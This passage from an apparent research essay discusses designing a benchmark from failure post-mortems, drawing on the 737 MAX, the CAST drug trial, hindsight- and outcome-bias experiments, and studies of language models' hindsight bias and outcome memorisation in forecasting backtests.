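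Other findings about the aircraft need more sorting. Indonesia's transport safety committee listed nine contributing factors in its final report on Lion Air (2019). Some concern Boeing's design, but one, a workshop's miscalibration of the replacement sensor, has nothing to do with Boeing's decision. A US House of Representatives committee found, in an investigation published in 2020, that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. That danger was therefore raised within Boeing and doesn't count as an omission there. The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Certification guidance assumed a response time of about four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test result, so a reference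 list for the FAA's decision would have to treat it as concealed.

The documents are a weaker point. Boeing's safety assessment is confidential, and outsiders know it mainly through investigators' descriptions. The House committee published many internal emails and presentations, but its staff chose them after the crashes because they were revealing. A decision file made from them would consist largely of warnings, whereas the people who approved the design had seen thousands of pages in which nothing seemed wrong.

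### Heart drugs and the CAST trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Patients with a lot of these beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, believing that fewer of them would mean fewer deaths. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute organised the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test this belief.

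The design favoured the drugs, because the researchers enrolled only patients whose extra beats had fallen sharply in an initial open trial of them. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue a drug that had reduced their extra beats or to take a placebo. Patients on two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, died so much more often than those on placebo that the researchers stopped giving both drugs in 1989. Echt and colleagues reported the deaths, which occurred over an average follow-up of ten months, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991.

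| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The difference is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The third drug, moricizine, went on to a second trial, which the researchers also stopped early.

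CAST therefore provides far stronger evidence of failure than anything in the Bangladesh dispute, but almost no evidence about who overlooked what. Random assignment lets researchers measure a drug's effect without knowing why anybody prescribed it, so they did not need to interview the doctors or read the minutes of the committees that had approved the drugs. In most cases there were no minutes to read, because thousands of doctors made the decision to prescribe separately.

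Most of those prescribing doctors had probably heard the two points a tester might think they had missed, and given them too little weight. The first is that the drugs might themselves cause fatal disturbances of rhythm. Cardiologists already knew that drugs of this type sometimes did so, and regulators had warned about it. The second is that suppressing extra beats might not prevent deaths. That was also under discussion, and was the reason for the trial.

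One important piece of evidence was missing. In 1980 British researchers tested a related drug, lorcainide, in a trial of 95 patients with heart attacks. Nine patients who took it died, compared with one in the placebo group. The researchers attributed the difference to chance, and the manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons. The results stayed unpublished until 1993, when Cowley and colleagues reported them as an example of publication bias. Doctors in the 1980s could not have known about these deaths, so a list for their decision cannot include them. A list for the researchers' decision not to publish could, but CAST does not cover that decision.

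The planning of CAST might make a better case than the prescribing of the drugs. Its planners originally intended to test only whether the drugs helped, because they thought serious harm unlikely. The trial's monitoring board added a statistical limit for harm. A protocol is a single document with identifiable authors, so a tester could give it to a model and check whether the model's response addresses what would happen if the drugs killed people. To reconstruct how the drugs had reached the market, the tester would need a history such as Thomas Moore's *Deadly Medicine* (1995).

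### Hundreds of reversals

CAST is one of many trials that have overturned an established practice, a result researchers call a medical reversal. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed articles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. It found 1,344 about a medical practice, of which 363 tested a practice already in use. Of these, 146 (40%) found that the practice was no better than what it had replaced, or was worse. Another 138 (38%) supported the practice, and 79 (22%) were inconclusive.

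Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) extended the search to two more journals and later years. They examined more than 3,000 randomised trials and found 396 reversals, or about 13% of the trials. The earlier survey's figure of 40% is higher because it is a share of only the tests of established practices. Reversals were 11% of all 1,344 articles in that survey.

Together the surveys list 542 failures, more than enough for a benchmark. But for most of them, the only omission a tester could extract is that nobody had properly tested whether the treatment helped patients. A model could get very high recall by responding to every case with "Is there a randomised trial with deaths as the outcome?", without understanding any of the treatments. It would also give the same response for the 138 practices that turned out to work.

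Some reversals are worth researching further. If a regulator's committee published a transcript of its debate about the treatment, or a historian studied how the treatment spread, a tester could establish what people discussed and what they left out. Testers could therefore use the surveys to find cases to investigate, but not as a source for the reference lists.

### Investigators and their methods

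Even a detailed post-mortem depends on where its investigators looked. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, compared eight manuals for accident investigators. Every manual assumed that accidents result from causes that combine and lead to one another in a traceable sequence. The manuals generally directed investigators towards people, technology, organisation and information. Lundberg and colleagues argue that investigators tend to find the kinds of cause their manual describes, and that those causes then become the problems people try to fix.

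Their evidence comes from manuals, so it cannot show how often finished reports miss something. The Bangladesh evaluations are a more direct example. The project had targets for reducing anaemia and deficiencies of vitamin A and iodine, but none of the studies White compared measured these conditions. If the designers overlooked something that made the vitamin programme fail, nobody would have found it, and a model that correctly noticed the problem would get no credit for it in its recall score.

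What investigators find also depends partly on their theory of what causes success. White's team began with a chain of steps from advice to healthier children, looked for missing links, and found that the advice had gone to the wrong people. Save the Children began from the view that poverty and poor services underlie malnutrition. It blamed poverty, unsafe water, illiteracy, lack of time and lack of health care, and recommended spending on those things. Both accounts may be right, but they would give a tester quite different lists of what decision-makers missed.

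An investigator also has to decide when to stop asking why. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on human error, observed in 1990 that people tend to stop when they reach a familiar cause they know how to remedy. White's team gave ten of the project's village workers a short test with four growth charts, and none recognised the one that showed a healthy child. The assessment attributes this to poor training and recommends more of it. That is sensible, but an investigator could also ask why the plan relied on charts that were so hard to read, or whether anybody had tried them out on village workers beforehand. Those questions are more useful for a reference list because they concern the plan.

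White's conclusions changed in emphasis within two months. The June 2005 assessment says the approach did worse in Bangladesh than elsewhere mainly because it was poorly implemented and mothers lacked resources. The August 2005 study identifies two missing links: the neglect of men and mothers-in-law, and the focus on weight gained during pregnancy. Both reports draw on the same research and mention all four points, but a tester who took only the headline findings would get two lists with nothing in common.

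Investigators may also have a stake in the answer. Ethiopia's investigators published their final report on Flight 302 in December 2022 and blamed MCAS and the faulty sensor data. The NTSB objected that they had paid too little attention to the crew's performance. It also thought a bird had probably struck the sensor, while the Ethiopians suspected an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's manufacture. Ethiopian Airlines belongs to the Ethiopian state and Boeing is an American company, so each side's conclusion was convenient for its own country. France's investigators, who had less at stake, agreed with the NTSB that the report included too little about the crew.

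### Keeping only what several inquiries found

A defender of the test can reply that no single inquiry has to be right. If several groups with different methods and interests investigate the same failure, the tester can compare their reports and keep only the findings they share. This should remove errors that come from one group's manual or loyalties.

Keeping only the findings that several investigations share works well for the 737 MAX. The NTSB, the Indonesian investigators, the House committee and an international panel of aviation authorities all criticised the assumptions about how pilots would respond. The miscalibrated sensor and the bird strike would be excluded, but a test of Boeing's decision doesn't need them. The NTSB also took part in the Indonesian investigation, as international rules allow for the country where an aircraft was designed, so their agreement counts for a little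 less. But the House committee had its own powers to demand documents, and its staff reached much the same view.

In Bangladesh the same rule excludes the best-known finding, that husbands or mothers-in-law controlled food. The published summary of Save the Children's report doesn't mention it. Cartwright and Hardie emphasise it, but they rely on White's evaluation, so they don't count as a separate inquiry. White and Save the Children agree that mothers lacked the money and time to follow the advice. The Bank had already considered poverty before it approved the project, so lack of time is the only shared finding likely to qualify as an omission. *Nutrition-Related Caring Practices and Women's Time Constraints*, a study of women in the project, gives it some further support. The most hard-pressed women were slightly better off than the very poorest. They had some paid work and could barely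 look after their children at harvest time.

Even that agreement isn't fully independent. White's team reanalysed data that Save the Children had collected, and one of the charity's researchers reviewed the team's study before publication. Two inquiries that use the same data can repeat its errors, and they can also miss the same thing, as all the evaluators did with vitamin A.

Keeping only shared findings also makes the test easier, since several groups are most likely to agree on what is most obvious. It would be better to keep every item that meets the four conditions, record how many inquiries support it, and report recall for the shared items separately. Otherwise, a model's response to the Bangladesh proposal could include the question of who does the shopping and get no credit for it.

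## Hindsight bias and the absence of successes

Both the investigators who write a post-mortem and the tester who draws a reference list from it know that the plan failed. That knowledge can distort their judgment of whether a competent person could have discovered an omitted consideration in time and whether it might have changed the decision, which are two of the four conditions such a consideration must meet. The outcome also affects which cases get chosen, because inquiries rarely examine plans that went well. A benchmark built from inquiries would therefore contain almost only failures, and a model that condemned every plan would do well on it.

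### Two biases

Hindsight bias affects judgments of how foreseeable an outcome was. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) says that it arises when people do not realise how much observing an event has changed their view of the world. Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew.

After the new bus network collapses, a resident who says that anybody could have seen it coming is showing hindsight bias. Another resident shows outcome bias by calling the councillors incompetent because the network collapsed, even while accepting that nobody could have predicted it.

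In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey separated outcome bias from hindsight bias by telling people the risk in advance. In one case, a 55-year-old man has stopped work because of chest pain, and his doctor decides on a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients. The man survives in one version and dies in the other. Participants rated the doctor's decision on a seven-point scale, from clearly correct to incorrect and inexcusable, and gave it lower ratings when the man died. Both versions state the same 8% risk, so the difference can't come from thinking the doctor should have known more. Baron and Hershey found the same pattern in five studies of medical decisions and gambles. The participants they asked said outcomes should not affect such ratings.

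### The experiments on hindsight

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the 1975 article that reported the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Each event had four possible outcomes, which for the war were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the account. Each of four other groups read an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

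Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. False reports also raised estimates. The Gurkhas lost the war, but students who had read that they won gave them a 38% chance of victory, compared with 21% among students who did not know the result. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The effect was greatest for the outcomes that had seemed least likely beforehand.

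The students also rated how important each fact in the account had been, from one to seven. The fact that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses scored 4.3 among students who did not know the result, 5.8 among those told the British had won and 4.1 among those told the Gurkhas had won. Knowing the outcome changed which facts seemed important but hardly changed the average rating for the whole account.

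Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have done had they not known the outcome. The reported outcome still gained 9.2 points. Another 94 had to guess what uninformed students had answered, and the reported outcome gained 8.7 points. This last task is the closest to a post-mortem, in which an investigator has to reconstruct how things looked to somebody else.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the work, with mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect of 0.6 standard deviations. Two later studies, which also looked at symptoms of depression, did not find the bias. The size of the bias in any particular group of annotators is therefore hard to predict.

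A legal experiment is even closer to the tester's problem. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should pay someone to watch a drawbridge that might become blocked and cause a flood. The city had to take this precaution if the chance of a flood was above 10%. Some participants decided before any flood had happened. Others considered much the same evidence at a trial after a flood, and decided whether the city had been negligent.

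| What participants knew | Share who thought the precaution necessary |
|---|---|
| No flood had happened yet | 24% |
| The flood had happened | 57% |
| The flood had happened, and they had a warning about hindsight bias | 56% |

It is reasonable for people to change their minds somewhat after a flood. Fischhoff points out that an outcome is evidence, so somebody who sees a bridge cause a flood has learned something about bridges. But the city did not have that evidence when it made its decision, and the trial was about what it could have foreseen.

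### How the bias gets into the answer key

Fischhoff's two measurements correspond to the two vulnerable conditions. When an outcome seems likelier than it was, the facts that pointed to it seem easier to find. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." The bus auditor, knowing that passengers have left, sees a warning in the word "August" beside the passenger counts, which to a councillor was one date among hundreds of figures.

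The shift in importance is a separate problem, because a point can be knowable and still not matter much. If the town's buses had filled with passengers, the missing allowance for drivers' breaks would have made the buses a few minutes late, and the council would have adjusted the timetable. After the collapse, the same omission looks like a reason to have stopped the scheme. An annotator who asks whether it might have changed the decision is in the same position as the participants at the trial.

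Both errors bias recall in favour of models that raise many concerns. If the list contains points that nobody could reasonably have found, or that were minor at the time, a model that raises only the serious, visible problems loses marks for omitting them, while a model that raises eighty concerns is more likely to match some of them by chance.

### Remedies and their costs

Telling annotators to disregard the outcome is the easiest remedy for hindsight bias, but Fischhoff's second experiment and the warning in the flood study suggest that it has very little effect.

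A stricter rule would count a point only if the tester can produce a source for it dated before the decision. Sources that would qualify include the 1992 study of American children, for the Bangladesh nutrition project, and the nineteenth-century accounts of suspension bridges destroyed by wind. The rule would exclude facts that emerged only later, such as the results of the unpublished lorcainide trial.

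The rule also excludes things that all the locals knew but nobody wrote down, so it would tilt the list towards technical and academic points. There may be no document recording that the road at the bus interchange is hard to cross, for example, though anyone who stood there would have noticed. An old source also doesn't show that a competent person would have found it. Someone who knows the answer can search for it directly, and a large enough library contains a warning about almost anything. A fairer search would start from the plan and be done by someone who doesn't know what went wrong.

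A dated source doesn't show whether a fact would have seemed important at the time. In the flood study, the people who considered the evidence in advance had the relevant facts, but three quarters of them thought the precaution unnecessary. To judge importance, the tester needs annotators who don't know the outcome. They would read the decision file, then a set of possible objections, and say whether each one would have made them delay, alter or drop the plan. The set should mix the auditor's four points with others that were true but turned out to be harmless. Otherwise the annotators could work out from the objections what had gone wrong.

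Competent annotators without hindsight might not think of the hospital's evening shift themselves, but they only have to judge how much it matters once somebody has pointed it out, which is far easier. The rating may still remove a few items whose importance was hard to see. Those may be among the most interesting on the list, since the test is about things that competent people miss.

Finding the annotators is also difficult. An expert on booster rockets can assess the objections to launching *Challenger*, but presumably almost all such experts know what happened to it. Experts who don't know the outcome are easier to find for less famous cases, but each case still needs several qualified people with hours to read the original papers.

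A summary would save those hours, but one written by someone who knows the outcome can reveal it. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) measured this effect in medicine in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*. They gave four language models different descriptions of the same emergency patients and asked them to choose each patient's diagnosis from 50 categories.

| Text the models read | Correct diagnoses |
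|---|---|
| Record made on arrival, with the patient's earlier medical history | 25.4% |
| Summary that a model wrote from the later hospital notes | 39.7% |
| History from the notes written at discharge | 45.3% |

Deleting disease names from every version lowered the scores by a few points but left the gaps as large as before, because the writers' choice of symptoms and terms was still informative enough. Patients may have really mentioned some of the extra detail on arrival, even though the short arrival record omits it, so Zhu and colleagues treat the gaps as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. Even so, deleting "the scheme failed" from an auditor's summary of the bus plan would probably not make the summary safe to give to annotators.

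### When a model drafts the list

A tester with hundreds of post-mortems to read will be tempted to have a language model extract the considerations that decision-makers missed. This can remove hindsight bias or add to it, depending on the model and the instruction.

Earlier models, now obsolete, clearly showed hindsight bias. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models on management decisions and scored their bias from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no bias. The average for hindsight bias was 0.33, and every model scored above zero. According to *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), Almeida and colleagues (2024) repeated a study of how hindsight affects judgements of legal responsibility and found much larger effects in models than in people.

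Recent results are less uniform. Matsuura and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Bias in Clinical Temporal Reasoning*, compared models' judgements of patients with and without the later part of the clinical record. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, summarises their result as shifts consistent with hindsight. Jhang asked models how likely an outcome was in 90 everyday situations, then asked again in a separate session that disclosed the outcome and told the model to set it aside. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash all gave slightly lower estimates after seeing the outcome, the opposite of what hindsight bias would produce. Without the instruction, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were about four points higher than with it. So the instruction that barely helped Fischhoff's students seems to work on some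 models, at least for simple probabilities. However, the situations come from a public dataset, so the models may have seen them before.

Nakayashiki's experiment is closer to drafting a reference list than to estimating a probability. Many AI agents write themselves a lesson after each job and read it before the next one. Nakayashiki tested whether models writing such lessons mistake bad luck for a bad decision. Each of 256 invented tasks offered two tools, one of which had worked 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. A model read about an earlier run in which an agent had used one of the tools, then wrote a lesson from it. Nakayashiki had assigned the run's success or failure regardless of whether the choice of tool was sound. A fresh session of the same model then saw the full record of both tools, the result of the last run and the lesson, and chose a tool.

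After the better tool had failed by chance, the 11 models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when they had the lesson from that failure, and in 0.4% when they had an irrelevant note instead. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in either condition. One of Opus's lessons reads, "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)." Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time. The effect was much smaller when the record stated that failures were independent one-off events. Without that statement, a recent failure might mean that the tool had broken, so switching was not clearly a mistake.

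Lessons from lucky successes, where the worse tool had happened to succeed, did much less damage and hardly changed the models' choices (0.4% against 0.3%). The wording of the instruction may explain this, though Nakayashiki did not test it. After a failure, the model's instruction was to work out why the run had failed and how to prevent this, which presumes that something was wrong with the decision.

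Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instruction. One told the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand. The other used the same neutral wording after successes and failures, and allowed the writer to say that nothing needed to change.

| Share choosing the worse tool after the better one failed by chance | Usual instruction | Judge the decision, not the outcome | Neutral wording, "no change" allowed |
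|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |

"List what the decision-makers overlooked" presumes that they overlooked something, as the usual instruction does. A tester should instead ask whether the report identifies any omission, and accept "none" as an answer. The tester can also run Fischhoff's experiment on the drafting model by giving it the decision file in two fresh sessions, adding in one that the plan failed and in the other that it succeeded. If the model rates the importance of the same objections differently in the two sessions, the tester shouldn't use it to rate importance. This check is hard to do with people, because they can't unlearn the first version. With a model, it works only for cases that the model doesn't already remember.

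### A test made only of failures

Even with a perfect reference list, the choice of plans to test can still be a problem. The managers on the *Challenger* call looked only at flights with heat damage and concluded that temperature didn't matter. A tester who looks only at failed plans can make a similar mistake about a model.

Suppose the tester asks for an overall verdict on each plan as well as a list of flags, and includes ten failed plans and ten *matched successes*, decisions that resembled the failed ones when they were made but turned out well. If the model calls 8 of the failed plans and 7 of the successes seriously flawed, the first result is less impressive than it would seem alone.

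What this means for the council officer depends on how many plans fail in ordinary life. If 20% do, then out of 100 plans the model raises the alarm about 16 of the 20 that will fail and 56 of the 80 that will succeed. The share of its alarms that are right is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.16}{0.72} \approx 22\%.$$

Before asking the model, the officer could already assume a 20% chance of failure. The alarm has raised it by two percentage points. A failures-only test would rank this model above a far more useful one:

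| Model | Alarms in 10 failures | Alarms in 10 matched successes | Share of alarms that are right if 20% of plans fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to everything | 10 | 10 | 20% |
| The model above | 8 | 7 | 22% |
| A more selective model | 6 | 1 | 60% |

Ten successes are too few for a firm conclusion. With 7 alarms in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true alarm rate for successes runs from about 35% to 93%. Over that range, the share of alarms that are right falls from 36% to 18%, even if the 80% rate for failures is exact. That share also depends on the assumed failure rate. If half of all plans failed, 53% of the same model's alarms would be right, only three percentage points better than predicting that every plan would fail.

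Measuring precision catches some of this, since reviewers can reject foolish objections. But if the reviewers know the plan failed, outcome bias may lead them to accept objections they would have dismissed in a plan that worked. The tester can check for this bias by including successful plans and using reviewers who don't know which plans failed.

### Finding matched successes

A tester has to match each failure with a comparison case using only information that was available when the decision was made. For example, a tester might list every nutrition project that the World Bank approved in the mid-1990s, pair each failure with a project of similar size and design, and only then look up how the second project turned out. Choosing a success because it seems well planned would reintroduce hindsight bias.

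The Tamil Nadu programme, which the Bangladesh project's designers copied, is an obvious comparison. The two plans looked alike, and a model could raise the objection that mothers may not control the family's food against either one. Cartwright and Hardie's account suggests that this was a serious problem in Bangladesh but not in Tamil Nadu. A model that gives the objection equal weight in both cases probably isn't using the information about the families in the files. The comparison is imperfect because the Tamil Nadu programme came first and its reputation was part of the case for the Bangladesh plan.

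Medicine offers more pairs of successes and failures. The ten-year survey of medical reversals found almost as many established practices that held up when researchers tested them as practices that did not, all from the same journal and period.

Successes take more work to prepare than failures because nobody has held an inquiry into them. Researchers have no auditor's report listing which documents the council had or whom to ask for them. Some of the successes may also be failures that nobody has examined closely. The Bank's own staff rated the Bangladesh project "satisfactory", and without White's fuller assessment the test could have included it as a success by mistake.

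### Successes that were only lucky

A plan can succeed despite a serious omission. The crew of a shuttle launched in cold weather in January 1985 came home safely, although hot gas had got past the seals. If a test used that launch as the matched success for *Challenger*, it would score a model's correct warning about the seals as a false alarm.

This objection changes how to read the score, but it isn't a reason to leave successes out. Imagine an omission that is present in 60% of failed plans and 20% of successful ones. A model that detected it perfectly, and raised no other alarms, would sound the alarm in just those plans. With 20% of all plans failing, the share of its alarms followed by failure would be

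$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.12}{0.28} \approx 43\%.$$

The remaining 57% would be correct warnings about plans that succeeded despite their flaws. A tester should therefore not expect a figure near 100%, even from an excellent model. Comparing failures with successes is still informative, because an omission that makes failure more likely will be more common among the failures. Alarm rates of 80% for failures and 70% for successes would suggest that most of the model's objections have little to do with what makes plans fail.

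Reviewers who don't know the outcomes can handle some lucky successes case by case. If the model flags a successful plan for ignoring the cold, they can check whether it does and whether that was dangerous. If both are true, the flag counts as valid regardless of the plan's outcome. These checks take a lot of work, and the reviewers may overlook the same danger as the original planners.

Nakayashiki could avoid the problem because the tasks were invented. The record showed which tool was better, so a good choice that failed was easy to tell from a bad one. Historical cases rarely come with such a record. The nearest equivalent is a large medical trial such as CAST, where luck has less influence than in a single launch or town. A tester who wants successes that weren't just luck should probably start with treatments that held up in trials of that size, though finding out what the people who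 adopted them had considered will take extra research.

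## Forecasting tests on past events and remembered outcomes

The model taking the test can have hindsight too, if it remembers the outcome or the post-mortem from its training text. Nobody has run the proposed test, so we don't yet know how much this contamination would raise recall. But researchers have measured how remembered outcomes affect a similar test, the backtest, in which a model predicts a past event as if from an earlier date.

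### How a backtest works

Suppose a tester tells a model that it is the day of the council's vote and asks three yes-or-no questions about the following year. The model gives a 70% chance that passenger numbers will fall, 20% that the drivers will strike and 60% that the scheme will go over budget. In fact the numbers fell, the drivers did not strike and the scheme kept to its budget.

Researchers usually score such answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so the model's score is

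$$\frac{(0.7-1)^2+(0.2-0)^2+(0.6-0)^2}{3}=\frac{0.09+0.04+0.36}{3}\approx 0.16.$$

Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Like the proposed test, a backtest uses a past date and an outcome that the tester knows and the model should not. But in a backtest, the tester supplies the question. A model asked whether the drivers will strike doesn't have to think of a strike itself, and the question "Will nurses on the evening shift be able to get home by bus?" reveals the whole hospital problem. So even an excellent Brier score isn't evidence that the model would have raised the problem without being asked.

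A model can do well on a backtest by remembering only that the network failed, but to match the reference list in the proposed test, it needs the reasons. A vague memory of a collapse wouldn't include details such as when the last bus leaves the hospital, so backtests probably exaggerate how much such a memory would help in the proposed test. They also don't measure the worse case, in which the model was trained on the post-mortem itself.

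### Telling the model to forget

The simplest remedy for remembered outcomes is to tell the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction on nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Every model could have seen the answers to some of the questions in training, and none could have seen the answers to the rest.

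| | Older questions | Newer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 201 | 276 |
| When the answer became known | Before the earliest training cutoff of any model | After the latest training cutoff of any model |
| Average Brier score, models | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Average Brier score, Metaculus users | 0.232 | 0.243 |

The two sets were probably about equally hard, judging by the users' scores from the first two weeks after each question opened. But the models did far better on the older set than on the newer one, where they barely beat always guessing 50%.

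Li and colleagues then told the models to use only what was known before 1 January 2023, a date earlier than any of the answers. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done about as badly on the older questions as on the newer ones. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two sets.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage makes an outcome harder to suppress. If so, the instruction might work for a company's missed sales target, but it is least useful for the cases a tester would most like to include. Policy failures with several thorough inquiries, such as the 737 MAX case, have usually been in the news for years.

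Reading a model's reasoning sometimes exposes the remaining leaks. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and cited votes in the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments that took place after the simulated forecast date. But when Li and colleagues had another model check the written reasoning on the older questions for such slips, it found none in more than 98% of the reasoning, and the advantage on those questions remained. Models trained to reason at length had slightly fewer slips but a larger remaining advantage (0.097, against 0.067 for the others).

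Readers can't always tell from a model's reasoning whether it remembered the outcome. A Gemini model had to estimate the chance that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024. It reasoned that ceasefires within a year are fairly rare, suggested 10% to 20% as a starting point, and answered 4%. Nothing in that reasoning comes from after the date the model was supposed to be forecasting from. The lower figure may reflect memory or a sensible view of the war, and the text doesn't show which.

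*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested how well telling a model to pretend it is an earlier date suppresses its later knowledge. The three models tested changed their answers to fit the pretended date about 82.5% of the time on direct questions of fact, such as who is president, but about 19.2% of the time on questions about events that depended on something they were supposed to have forgotten. For example, a model told that it is 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics to take place in 2020, since it can't know that a pandemic will delay them.

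Two reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions, at roughly 50% and 70%. The tasks differ, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the larger gap that Li and colleagues found for reasoning models. A model can work out that the Olympics happen every four years and give the answer an uninformed person would give, but it has no similar way to work out which objections to a bus plan it would have failed to think of.

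### Memory or fresher knowledge?

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, argue that comparing scores before and after a training cutoff cannot show contamination. They scored five leading models only on questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised them. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 on a scale based on the Brier score.

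Zhang and Stadie attribute this to recency, meaning that a model's training text is legitimately more informative about the months close to its cutoff. Text that ends in December gives a fair picture of January but a stale one of the following autumn. When they restricted all five models to questions from the same few months of 2026, the differences shrank to 0.017 or less and none was significant.

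They also prove that a larger backtest would not help. Write the model's observed error on older questions as

$$m = m_0 - L,$$

where $m_0$ is the error it would have made using only legitimate knowledge and $L$ is the help it got from memory. The tester sees only $m$. With an observed Brier score of 0.11, the honest score could be anything from 0.11 to 1, so memory could account for anything from nothing to 0.89. Asking more questions measures $m$ more exactly and leaves that range as wide as before.

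Something from outside the scores has to narrow it, and Zhang and Stadie propose two candidates:

- **The cutoff date.** Background knowledge should go stale gradually, while memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. If scores suddenly get worse there, memory is the likely reason.
- **A clean comparison model.** A second model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes, but whose knowledge goes stale at a similar rate, shows how much the scores would have changed anyway. The tester subtracts its change from that of the model under test.

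To check these methods, the researchers trained two copies of one model on the same text, including invented news documents about 988 forecasting questions, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. The copy trained on the outcomes did better, and its advantage grew with repetition, from about 0.01 after one document to 0.063 after 64. Its scores worsened by 0.052 at the artificial cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the other copy. The method correctly located the contamination but overstated its size, since the true average advantage was 0.024.

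Even a faint memory of the outcome distorts scores considerably. Suppose a model without that memory would have given a 40% chance to something that happened, for a squared error of 0.36. If memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, the forecast rises to 70% and the error falls to 0.09, a reduction of three quarters.

Real models showed weaker effects. DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 had no significant jump at their own cutoffs. GPT-5.5 had a significant jump of 0.078 when Zhang and Stadie compared it with forecasts that older models from the same family had made in real time, though only 60 of the questions came before the cutoff. When they compared it with models from other companies, the jump was smaller and not significant. These tests could easily miss jumps smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11, so they don't rule out such jumps in the other models.

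### What survives of the first result

Zhang and Stadie do not discuss the study by Li and colleagues, but their objection applies to its main comparison. Including Metaculus users does not remove the problem, because they could read current news when answering both sets of questions. Their scores show that the newer questions were no harder for people with up-to-date information, which the models lacked.

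The 52% has another weakness. A model that perfectly obeyed the instruction would be forecasting from January 2023. The older questions all resolved within about 15 months of that date, while the newer ones resolved at least two years after it, so even that model would probably have shown some gap.

The better evidence comes from questions answered in the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before that of DeepSeek-V3.2.

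| Brier score | Last quarter of 2024 | Questions after both cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, which could have seen the 2024 answers | 0.136 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1, which could not | 0.204 | 0.21 |

GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that were new to both models, so greater ability doesn't explain DeepSeek's lead in late 2024. Comparing the two is close to the comparison with a clean model that Zhang and Stadie recommend. DeepSeek's score worsened by about 0.09 on the new questions and GPT-5.1's by less than 0.01, which suggests an effect of roughly 0.09 from memory. But DeepSeek's training text also ended about three months later, so some of its lead could come from knowing the background to the questions better.

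Li and colleagues also found that scores worsened abruptly at each model's own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Their quarterly averages can't distinguish a sudden jump from a steep slope very well. But the differences that Zhang and Stadie attribute to recency were no larger than 0.061, over periods of up to 21 months. Recency would have to affect scores much faster than that to explain a change of 0.17 within a quarter.

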